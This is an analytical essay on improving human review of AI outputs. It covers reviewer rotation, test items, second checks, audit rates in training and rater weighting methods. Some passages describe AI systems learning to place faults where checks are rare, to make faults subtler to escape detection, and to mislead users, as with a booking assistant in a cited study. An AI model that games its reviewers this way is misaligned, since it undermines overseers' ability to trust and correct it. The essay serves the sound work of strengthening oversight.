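Financial auditing rotates reviewers on a schedule that everyone knows in advance. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over after five years. The rule is meant to keep partners from becoming too close to the companies they audit and to let someone new examine the accounts.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used a regulator's confidential records on 3,333 companies from 2008 to 2014. The records covered 3,852 changes of audit partner, 62% of them at the five-year limit. The researchers judged audit quality by measures such as unusual accounting adjustments, later corrections to the accounts and problems that inspectors found. On average, quality didn't decline over a partner's term, and a new partner brought little improvement. But companies announced corrections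 to earlier accounts more often soon after a change, perhaps because new partners had found old mistakes.

Audits took about 2.2% more hours in a partner's first year than in the third, while fees were about 1.4% lower. Gipper told CFO Dive that audit firms know the change is coming and invest in a smooth handover. For example, the incoming partner may shadow the outgoing one. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of the study, also reports evidence of this shadowing.

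Replacing the whole audit firm is more disruptive. Italian law has required it since 1975. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that new firms there worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* (Zanella) describes another Italian study, in which quality was highest in a firm's third and last three-year term, when the firm had less reason to please the client because it couldn't be reappointed.

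Other European studies are more favourable to rotation, though they disagree about whether it helps more to change the audit firm or the partner. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found evidence of a fresh look when companies changed audit firms, and suggests that individual partners have less influence. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* found that in Italy, new partners seemed to improve audit quality and changing the firm as well added nothing.

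It is therefore unclear whether rotating auditors helps, even though clients pay their auditors and a long relationship creates an obvious temptation to be lenient. A model can't pay its reviewer, so there is one less reason to rotate reviewers in AI oversight. The drawbacks of a handover apply more clearly, and may be greater. A new audit partner inherits a team and its files, but the person supervising an agent may be the only one who knows what it has been asked to do and which of its mistakes have already been fixed. The case for moving reviewers on a fixed schedule is therefore weak unless they are becoming tired or complacent.

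### Hiding the reviewer from the model

Blinding works best when a conversation is rated by people who took no part in it. The developer keeps raters' names and histories out of the model's input and draws each rater at random from the whole pool after the model has answered. Every conversation then has the same chance of reaching a weak rater, and the model can't use anything in the conversation to predict who will rate it.

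Matching raters to subjects makes assignments somewhat predictable again, because a question about chemistry will probably go to a chemist. Capping the probability of any one assignment limits this too. Jecmen and colleagues wanted conferences to be able to publish their match scores and assignment software without revealing who had reviewed each paper. With a cap of q, even someone who has both can put the probability that a given reviewer handled a given paper no higher than q.

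Blinding achieves little when people rate their own conversations, because their messages can reveal what kind of rater they are, as happened with the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study.

A developer could ask someone else to judge those conversations, but the new rater would have to read a private conversation and may not know what the user wanted or whether the advice worked. Someone new reviewing an agent's actions would also lack context, and couldn't easily tell, for example, whether a report is confidential. Hiding who will review an answer also doesn't help when the answer would mislead nearly everyone.

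### Shorter shifts

Rotation can also address fatigue. If catch rates fall over a session, replacing reviewers before they tire should help. In laboratory studies of vigilance, a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline.

The best shift length depends on how much a newcomer has to learn. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of flaws when fresh, and the rate climbs steadily to 30% over four hours. Suppose also that after each change, the newcomer's miss rate is 10 percentage points higher for the first half hour because they lack context.

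| Length of shift | Average miss rate without handover costs | Average miss rate with handover costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20% | 21.3% |
| 2 hours | 15% | 17.5% |
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 17.5% |

Shorter shifts would always be better if handovers had no downside. When the model includes that downside, one-hour and two-hour shifts do equally well, and the best length is about an hour and 25 minutes. Short shifts should work better for rating single chatbot answers, which takes little context, than for supervising an agent through a long task.

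Rotating reviewers might help only a little, since testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter shifts also leave dangerous commands as rare as before, and people miss rare problems even when rested.

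## Auditing reviewers with test cases and second checks

An organisation can rotate reviewers, assign them at random and hide their identities without knowing which of them are weak. To find out, it has to audit them. It can mix *known-answer items*, test cases with an established correct verdict, into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer gets right. Or it can run *second checks*, in which a slower or more expert person judges a random share of the outputs the reviewer has already judged.

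Known-answer items measure a reviewer's false approval rate directly, because the organisation already knows which items are bad. Some items have to be good outputs, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks. The score covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Second checks cover the faults the system actually produces and also show how many bad outputs are getting through, but they miss any fault that the second checker overlooks too.

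### How many test cases it takes

In the earlier pool of ten reviewers, nine catch 90% of flaws and one catches 20%. Suppose the company gives each reviewer five flawed test items and investigates anyone who catches fewer than three. The weak reviewer fails this test 94% of the time, while a careful reviewer fails it less than 1% of the time.

Smaller differences take far more items. A standard approximation is

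n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the catch rate of a careful reviewer and p₁ that of a weaker one. The number 1.645 limits the chance of failing a careful reviewer to 5%, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of failing the weaker one. With catch rates of 90% and 80%, n is about 101. The approximation is poor for small numbers, so the first three rows below come from exact calculations.

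| Catch rate of the weaker reviewer | Bad test items needed to tell them from a 90% reviewer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 70% | 33 |
| 80% | about 100 |

If each reviewer judges 200 outputs a day and one in fifty is a bad test item, the company can expose the reviewer who catches only 20% of bad outputs within two days. Identifying one who catches 80% takes 100 test items, or five working weeks, and the person's attention may have changed by then. At two minutes per verdict, ten reviewers need about 33 hours in total to judge 100 items each. Writing the items may well take longer, since an expert who spends an hour on each realistic fault needs 100 hours.

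The reviewers who are hardest to identify also do less damage individually. If each output goes to one reviewer at random, replacing the reviewer who catches 20% of flaws with a careful one cuts the share of flaws that pass from 17% to 10%. Replacing a reviewer who catches 80% would cut it only from 11% to 10%. Having many moderately weak reviewers is a bigger problem, but the company can detect it by adding up everyone's results.

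If a careful reviewer has a 5% chance of failing the 100-item test by bad luck, there is a 37% chance that at least one of nine careful reviewers will fail. It therefore makes sense to give more test items after a failure before retraining or removing anyone.

### Why second checks cost more

Second checks are a slow way to assess individual reviewers when bad outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are bad, a second checker has to go through about 500 outputs that a reviewer has already checked to find five bad ones, and about 10,000 to find a hundred.

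Preference labels are also hard to audit because a careful annotator and an expert may legitimately disagree. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who sometimes clicks at random. For three of four public datasets, the expert would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes the expert knows exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. The researchers point out that a company able to pay for so much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

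An example shows why the numbers are so high. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer the same answer in each pair. A careful annotator would then agree with an expert 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and one who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs would agree 56.4% of the time. By the formula above, it would take about 8,200 checks to tell them apart by agreement alone. If 95% of careful people would prefer the same answer, it would take about 140.

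The researchers suggest giving annotators some pairs twice instead and checking whether their answers match. If an attentive person repeats their choice 95% of the time, about 80 repeats would expose someone who clicks at random on a fifth of pairs. But in the small study of chatbot memory described earlier, people repeated their choice only 68% of the time, and at that rate exposing the same random clicker would take about 1,500 repeats. Repeats also can't expose a rater who consistently falls for the same kind of wrong answer.

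### Test items that look like real work

These calculations favour test items with clear answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) also require the items to look like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to select the pairs of answers with the largest gaps in score, and recommend that human experts then filter the list. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by score gap.

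They then compared such items with a common survey trick, a question that is just an instruction to select the first option, using 90 paid annotators. The researchers compared accuracy on ordinary pairs between annotators who got every test item right and those who made at least one mistake. The gap was larger with the realistic items, so these were better at identifying good annotators.

Pairs of responses on which a reward model is very confident are probably easy to judge, so they expose carelessness better than lack of skill. If the reward model has learned to prefer flattery, it may even select items whose supposed correct answer is wrong. A test item for oversight should be hard but have an answer that is known for certain. Examples include a program that looks right but fails thorough tests, and an argument that rests on an invented quotation.

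Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted items for years. Many countries require *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. Under European rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass an exam before they return to screening.

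Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images from one European airport with weapons digitally inserted. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of images unrealistic when the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

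Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the planted threats on average. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats, but can still be used to compare screeners, because those who do well on planted threats also tend to do well on a separate detection test.

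Reviewers may catch an obvious test item, such as a command that wipes a whole disk, every time and still miss a script that deletes one folder too many. The best test items therefore come from the system's own mistakes, collected from incidents, second checks and failed tests. These mistakes also need to be recent. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training with human feedback changed what wrong answers looked like, so items based on an older model's mistakes would have been too easy.

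### Do planted items keep people alert?

Planted items might also reduce misses, since people overlook more problems when problems are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 81 students searched a screen for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10% of 150 displays. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a target, four fifths of them with the same letter. In the ordinary displays, students found 68.7% of the targets without the additions and 74.4% with them. False alarms remained very rare.

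The improvement was mostly limited to the letter that the researchers planted often. Students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, students didn't get any better at finding a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter, which may explain these results. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees planted file deletions may look harder for deletions but not for leaked passwords.

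Half the students in the main experiment saw the target circled after each planted display. The other half received no feedback but still got better at finding the letter that was planted often, so the researchers attribute most of the benefit to targets seeming more common. They still recommend feedback because it ensures that people notice the targets they missed.

This experiment used a very high rate of planted targets. They appeared in a quarter of all displays, which doubled the share with a target from 20% to 40%. If one AI output in a thousand is bad, a company would have to plant a fault in about one output in ten to raise the share of faulty outputs to 10%. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues used a more realistic rate and gave no feedback, and specialists still missed almost a third of the planted cancers.

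Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that hadn't, and in which screeners said it made the job more engaging. But these airports may differ in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check. Planted items probably help people stay alert to the faults they represent, but a company can't count on a few of them to prevent misses.

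### Keeping the tests private and up to date

Reviewers who recognise test items can do well on them and neglect the rest, so a company has to keep the items private and replace them. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a closely related problem, in which a developer trains a model and an evaluator tests it without knowing every task that matters to society.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might be on the list. A well-informed developer may then prepare for tasks the evaluator has never heard of. Using a private list works only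 as far as the developer's guesses match what matters to society.

Each test also reveals something about the list. Truong and colleagues prove that, if the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, then after t rounds

loss to society ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + N)

Here k is the number of tasks revealed per round, N is the total number of tasks, and B is the largest score difference that any one task can produce between two models. With 400 tasks, the limit after ten rounds is 9% of its maximum if 4 tasks are revealed per round, and 44% if 32 are. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score noisier.

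The remedy is to keep adding tasks that fill the list's gaps, which the evaluator can find through user complaints, incident reports and reviews of the list's coverage. Adding new questions of the kinds already on the list isn't enough. In a simulation based on a public set of exam questions, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never corrected the list, but rose and then fell when the evaluator made corrections. The loss was small throughout, less than 0.01 on a scale where good models scored around 0.5. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating the list, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate.

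This applies to reviewers only by analogy, because they aren't model developers. But like the letter-search results, it suggests that people prepare for the tests they expect. A company should therefore vary the kinds of fault it plants as well as the individual items, and not tell reviewers which kinds to expect.

How a company rewards good scores also matters. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse a bonus for passing a test, and find that as the test becomes more precise, annotators who know the pass mark can safely reduce their effort towards the minimum needed to pass. Quadrupling the number of test items therefore cuts the company's loss from imperfect monitoring by only slightly more than half. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that if pay rises steadily with the score, quadrupling the items cuts the loss by about three quarters. Both results describe the long-run trend in a simplified model,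 but they favour graded pay over a single pass mark.

### What double reading found

Breast cancer screening has the longest record of second checks. In the Dutch study by Coolen and colleagues, second readers found extra cancers but also raised more false alarms. Of the extra invasive cancers, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first readers found, so the extra finds may have been less urgent on average. The extra reading was cheap, because radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of each examination. The researchers caution that first readers might have looked harder if they had known nobody would check after them.

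Other studies differ on how much a second reader adds. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compared the two methods for 28,636 women and reported 148 cancers detected with double reading and 137 with single reading, a difference that could be due to chance. AHRQ PSNet's *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (2018) describes an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms in England, where a third reader or a panel usually settles disagreements. There, a second reader led to more detected cancers and fewer women called back. A second check therefore needn't increase false alarms if someone examines the disagreements.

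Organisations can also concentrate second checks where they are most likely to find mistakes. In the Dutch programme, the technicians who took the X-rays noted whether they would call the woman back. When a technician would have done so but both radiologists said no, a supervising radiologist looked again. This led to only 22 more callbacks. Six of those women (27%) had cancer, compared with 13% of those called back by the second readers.

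*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half of whom had standard double reading. For the other half, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and also helped them detect cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with equally few false alarms. According to a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI reduced reading work by 44.2%. Because the AI also assisted the readers, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from directing the second checks.

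An AI system could learn during training to produce faults in whatever kind of output nobody checks twice, whereas a tumour doesn't adapt to the screening programme. A company that directs most second checks to risky outputs should therefore also give a second check to a random sample of the others.

### Audits as part of the training signal

Second checks can also change what an AI system learns, if the developer uses their results in training. Suppose a bad output that a reviewer has approved earns G more reward than honest work would have. The developer audits a share a of approved outputs, and a second check detects the fault with probability d. If it does, the developer cancels the gain and imposes a loss of L. The average gain from the bad output is

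(1 − ad) × G − ad × L = G − ad(G + L)

so bad outputs stop paying once

a > G / (d(G + L))

| Loss if detected (L), when the gain (G) is 1 | Chance that a second check detects the fault (d) | Audited share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | more than 62.5% |
| 9 | 80% | more than 12.5% |
| 9 | 50% | more than 20% |
| 9 | 5% | impossible (200%) |
| 99 | 80% | more than 1.25% |

Very large penalties make training erratic, even though they seem to let developers audit very few outputs. In the last row, the developer penalises only about 1% of bad outputs. If a batch of training data contains 50 bad outputs, there is a 61% chance that none is penalised, in which case the batch only teaches the system that bad outputs are rewarded. In the second row, that chance is about 0.5%. Developers also often cap or rescale extreme rewards, which would weaken the penalty. And if second checkers wrongly reject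 1% of good outputs, a 99-point penalty means the system loses an average of about 1 point per audited good output, as much as it gains from a fault.

A developer has to audit a larger share of approvals when some reviewers are weak. Suppose the system also loses 0.1 whenever the first reviewer rejects a bad output. A careful reviewer who approves 10% of bad outputs rejects nine for each one approved, so the system loses 0.9 for each gain of 1. With L = 9 and d = 80%, auditing just over 1.25% of that reviewer's approvals is enough. For a weak reviewer who approves 80% of bad outputs, the developer has to audit more than 12.2%. A developer who doesn't know which reviewers are weak has to apply the higher rate to everyone. Finding the weak reviewers first, using items with known answers, can avoid many of these second checks.

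### Do imperfect checks reward subtler faults?

The formula treats d as a single number, but second checkers detect some faults much more easily than others. Suppose they detect 90% of obvious faults and 10% of subtle ones, and the developer audits 20% of approvals with G = 1 and L = 9. An obvious fault then loses 0.8 on average, while a subtle one gains 0.8. Training would remove the obvious faults and make the subtle ones more common, and the falling number of detected faults would look like progress. Similarly, in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering out harmful replies taught the booking assistant to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

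Subtle faults may gain a system less than blatant ones. A system that invents a whole test result saves a lot of work, while one that slightly overstates a real result has done most of the work. If the subtle fault gains only 0.1, auditing 11% of approvals is enough to make it unprofitable, even though second checkers detect only a tenth of such faults. This argument doesn't apply to faults that are both subtle and valuable, such as a convincing wrong answer to a question the system can't solve.

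Better second checks are a stronger answer. A second checker can spend hours on an output that the first reviewer judged in minutes, run tests the system hasn't seen, look up every source, or wait to see whether the advice worked. These methods raise d most where facts can settle the matter, as in programming, and help less with moral advice or long-term plans. If the same argument would fool both the first reviewer and the second checker, d is close to zero and no amount of auditing is enough.

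Developers can also keep some second checks out of training and use them only to measure how often faults get through. This weakens deterrence a little, because those checks carry no penalty. But training can't directly teach the system to get past them, so the developer has a better chance of noticing if faults have become subtler. This works best if these checkers use different methods from the ones whose verdicts the system trains on.

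## Giving more weight to raters who have shown skill

An organisation that has audited its raters can keep the weak ones but count their judgments for less. It can give each rater a *reliability weight*, a number that sets how much that rater's judgments count when combined with others'. The organisation can apply these weights to votes on a panel. In training, the developer can multiply each preference label's influence on the reward model by the weight of the rater who gave it.

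In the earlier comparison of an accurate answer with a flattering one, the flattering answer won when weak raters supplied more than a third of the labels. If their labels count half as much as everyone else's, weak raters have to supply more than half of the labels for the flattering answer to win. If their labels count a quarter as much, they have to supply more than two thirds. This weighting helps only if the developer gives the low weights to the weak raters.

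### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose that half of all outputs are bad, that raters make mistakes independently, and that each judges correctly with a known probability p. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush that the group is right most often if it adds up votes with

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the rater is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, which is equivalent to adding logarithms. A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20. At 70% the weight is 0.85, and at 50% it is zero, because the rater does no better than chance.

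Suppose a panel has one rater who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 70% of the time.

| Who decides | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The best rater alone | 90.0% |
| A simple majority of the five | 89.0% |
| A vote with log-odds weights | 91.7% |

The weighted vote goes against the best rater only when all four others disagree with them. The four have a total weight of 4 × 0.85 = 3.40, which is more than the best rater's 2.20. If only three disagree, their total weight is less than that of the best rater and the remaining rater combined. The gain over a simple majority is small here. But if the other four were right only 55% of the time, the best rater would always decide the weighted vote, which would be right 90% of the time, compared with 72% for a simple majority.

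Berend and Kontorovich also show that the group's chance of error falls roughly exponentially as the sum of (p − ½) × weight across raters grows, where p is a rater's accuracy. By that measure, one rater with 90% accuracy adds about as much as 88 raters with 55% accuracy.

A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that someone who is consistently wrong is as informative as someone who is consistently right, because we can reverse their verdicts. The contractor who told Cox they deliberately picked the worst answer would therefore do little harm under these weights, if the developer's measure of accuracy detected the sabotage.

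A single accuracy figure hides the difference between approving bad outputs and rejecting good ones. It is better to weight the two verdicts separately:

weight of a rejection = ln(share of bad outputs rejected / share of good outputs rejected)

weight of an approval = ln(share of good outputs approved / share of bad outputs approved)

In the earlier pool of ten reviewers, the careful ones catch 90% of flaws, the weak one catches 20%, and each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs.

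| Reviewer | Weight of a rejection | Weight of an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.89 | 2.25 |
| Weak | 1.39 | 0.17 |

The weak reviewer's approval is almost worthless, but their objections still deserve attention. A company that removed this reviewer would lose those objections.

The number of objections needed also depends on how common flaws are. If only 1% of outputs are bad, the log-odds that an output is bad start at −4.6, so two careful raters must object before the output is more likely bad than good. A company should still block an output on less evidence if a missed flaw would be very harmful.

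### When accuracy is only an estimate

In practice, a company has to estimate p from test items, and a rater who gets five out of five right would seem to deserve an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule based on test scores is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For tests with very few items, they analyse the weight p − ½, which stays finite but can't make full use of one outstanding rater.

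Another remedy is to start by assuming that every rater is modestly accurate. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes software that by default gives each rater about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. A rater who then gets 5 out of 5 right has an estimated accuracy of 75% and a weight of 1.12, while one who gets 50 out of 50 right has an estimated accuracy of 94% and a weight of 2.84.

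### Estimating skill from the labels alone

Test items cost money, and many datasets have none. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to do without them. They wanted to estimate how often individual doctors made errors in recording patients' histories when nobody knew the true answers. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together. Applied to good and bad outputs, it works like this:

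1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional answer.
2. For each rater, work out what share of the provisionally good outputs they approved and what share of the provisionally bad ones. Also work out what share of all outputs is provisionally bad.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each output is bad. Multiply the share of bad outputs by each rater's probability of giving the verdict they gave if the output is bad. Do the same for good, then scale the two results to add up to 1.
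4. Go back to step 2, now counting an output that is 80% likely to be bad as 0.8 of a bad output and 0.2 of a good one. Stop when the figures no longer change.

Dawid and Skene called the process "slow but sure". Each round leaves the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, so the process settles on a solution, though not always the best one.

Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example of step 3 in which the method overrules a majority. Label 1 is correct for 20% of items and label 2 for the rest. Two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2.

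| Annotator | Chooses label 1 when it is correct | Chooses label 1 when label 2 is correct | Choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Label 1 |
| B | 65% | 30% | Label 1 |
| C | 90% | 20% | Label 2 |

For label 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For label 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Label 2 is therefore 89% likely to be correct, although it lost the vote. This probability is high partly because label 2 is more common, but it would still be 66% if both labels were equally common.

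Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 paid online annotators per sentence. It assigned labels with high confidence to most sentences, even for words that trained annotators had often disagreed on, and the labels cost less than half as much as those from the conventional approach. But high confidence means only that the annotators' labels fit the model well, and the model can be wrong.

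*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout, that an answer depends on the item only through its true label, and that raters' errors are independent once we know that label. Fatigue breaks the first assumption, because a weight that suits someone in the morning may be too high by late afternoon. Difficult items break the other two. In a project to mark names in text, one of the two authors found that annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed more often in error.

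### Reliability weights in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid–Skene method to train language models, in a version called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The true label for each pair of answers can be "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". For each true label, the method estimates how often each rater gives each of the three labels. A rater's reliability, q, is the average of their success rates for the three true labels.

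RGPO then discards pairs whose most probable label is a tie. For the rest, it measures how far the raters who picked a side agree:

P = total q of raters who prefer A / total q of raters who picked a side

s = 1 + P × log₂ P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

training weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The agreement score s is 1 when everyone picks the same answer and 0 when the two sides have equal total reliability. tanh flattens the differences in weight when agreement is high, and λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable raters, the weights are as follows.

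| Vote | Agreement score s | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Ordinary training would treat a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one. Here the unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MultiPref, which has 227 raters, and on HelpSteer2. They compared RGPO with training on equally weighted votes, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two variants, one of them SimPO. They then ran the models through two automatic tests, which measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, and Arena-Hard uses harder requests.

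| Model, method and data | AlpacaEval 2, equal votes → RGPO | Arena-Hard, equal votes → RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO, MultiPref | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| Qwen, DPO, MultiPref | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| Llama, DPO, HelpSteer2 | 28.8% → 31.8% | 35.0% → 36.7% |
| Llama, SimPO, HelpSteer2 | 28.6% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 26.1% |

RGPO usually helped. The largest improvement is less impressive than it looks, because Llama scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before any of this training. In the last row, SimPO lowered the score on that test, and RGPO only made the drop smaller.

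It's unclear how much of RGPO's gain comes from recognising skilled raters. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so it trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Leaving out ambiguous pairs may help regardless of who judged them. When Huang and colleagues removed only the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence, Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. When they weighted pairs by agreement without estimating raters' reliability, the score fell to 42.5%.

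HelpSteer2 is a further reason for doubt because it doesn't record who gave each label. Huang and colleagues used a label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. They argue that the positions differ systematically. That may be true, but a position doesn't identify a person whose skill can be measured. In MultiPref, where they did have rater identities, most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had simply labelled very few pairs.

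The two tests measure how good the models' answers seem to an automatic judge. They don't show whether raters with high scores approve fewer bad outputs.

### Correcting how raters use the scale

Raters can also differ in how they use numbers. One may give most answers 70 to 90 and another 30 to 60, although both rank the answers alike. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

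rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

A line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the pool's average. A rater's own estimate gets the share

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. On PRISM, with 1,394 raters, this cut the typical error in predicting someone's score from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100, or by 8.6%. On PluriHarms the error fell by 9.7%. Part of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the rewards, since it helps just to know how high a person usually scores.

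PEBS may make the scores of harsh and lenient raters comparable, but it does not weight raters by skill. If a rater falls for flattery and scores a flattering answer 90 and an accurate one 50, the flattering answer still ranks first after the correction, as long as the slope is positive. On PRISM, 68.3% of pairs were ranked correctly both with and without PEBS.

The same shrinkage would be useful for reliability weights. Suppose raters' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a rater scores 60% on a test. The best estimate of that rater's accuracy is about 75% if the test had five items and about 63% if it had a hundred.

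### When most of the panel is fooled

Suppose five raters judge 100 outputs, of which 40 are good, 30 are plainly bad and 30 are persuasive but wrong. All five judge the good and plainly bad outputs correctly. Three raters mistake all 30 persuasive outputs for good ones, and the other two reject them all.

| Raters | Agreement with the majority | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The three who are fooled | 100% | 70% |
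| The two who are careful | 70% | 100% |

Weights based on agreement with the majority would therefore favour exactly the wrong people.

The Dawid–Skene method makes the same mistake. It starts from the majority verdicts, so the fooled raters appear to make no errors and the careful ones appear to wrongly reject 30 of 70 good outputs. Because the fooled raters have supposedly never approved a bad output, step 3 then gives a persuasive output zero probability of being bad, and the next round leaves these estimates unchanged.

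A better starting point wouldn't solve this. If the method started from the correct answers, it would stay there, but the labels are about 10¹⁵ times more probable under the wrong answers, so an analyst who compared the two solutions by fit would choose the wrong one. The gap is this large because the method treats the three matching approvals as independent, and so gives a very low probability to their matching by coincidence.

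Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting raters by their consistency with themselves, for instance when a question is repeated or reworded. They propose combining several such checks by using either the average score or the lowest. Weighting by consistency avoids penalizing a careful minority for disagreeing. But the three fooled raters are perfectly consistent too, so all five would get the same weight and the majority would still win.

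Known-answer items can correct the weights if they include persuasive ones, such as programs that look right but fail thorough tests. Suppose each rater judges 20 test items, and the company estimates their accuracy after adding the eight imaginary ratings described above. The table compares the two sides' total log-odds weights when they disagree.

| Persuasive items among the 20 | Total weight of the three fooled raters | Total weight of the two careful raters | Who wins |
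|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 4.1 | Fooled |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | Fooled |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | Careful |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4.1 | Careful |

If the test has only easy items, every rater gets full marks, so it can't be used to decide who should get more weight. Three persuasive items are just enough, but two mistakes by the careful raters would reverse the result. With ten persuasive items, the result is secure.

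If all five raters had been fooled, they would all have failed the persuasive items. The company would at least discover the problem, but no set of weights could solve it. The company would need different raters or better ways of checking.

### What a few trusted checks can prove

Many pools may have more unreliable raters than reliable ones. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that even then, a manager can find most of the best items by judging a few personally. The result holds whatever the unreliable raters do, including collude, as long as the reliable ones rank items roughly as the manager would and make independent errors.

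The method depends on reliable raters agreeing with one another. If they make up a share α of the pool, they form one large group with similar rankings, and the pool can contain at most 1/α separate groups of that size. The manager checks which group's choices match the manager's own ratings and follows that group. The method also limits how many items each rater can place at the top, so nobody gains influence by approving everything.

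To pick the best share β of items, with an average quality at most ε below the ideal on a scale from 0 to 1, the manager needs on the order of

1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴) ratings from each rater

1 / (β × ε²) ratings of their own

leaving out constants and a logarithm. Neither number grows with the pool if the number of items grows in step with it. If the reliable share halves, each rater has to do eight times as much work.

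This is more a proof of principle than a practical recipe. With α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas require about 200 ratings from the manager, which is feasible, but more than 300,000 from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. It also covers the worst case, in which bad raters conspire, and ordinary weak raters don't do that.

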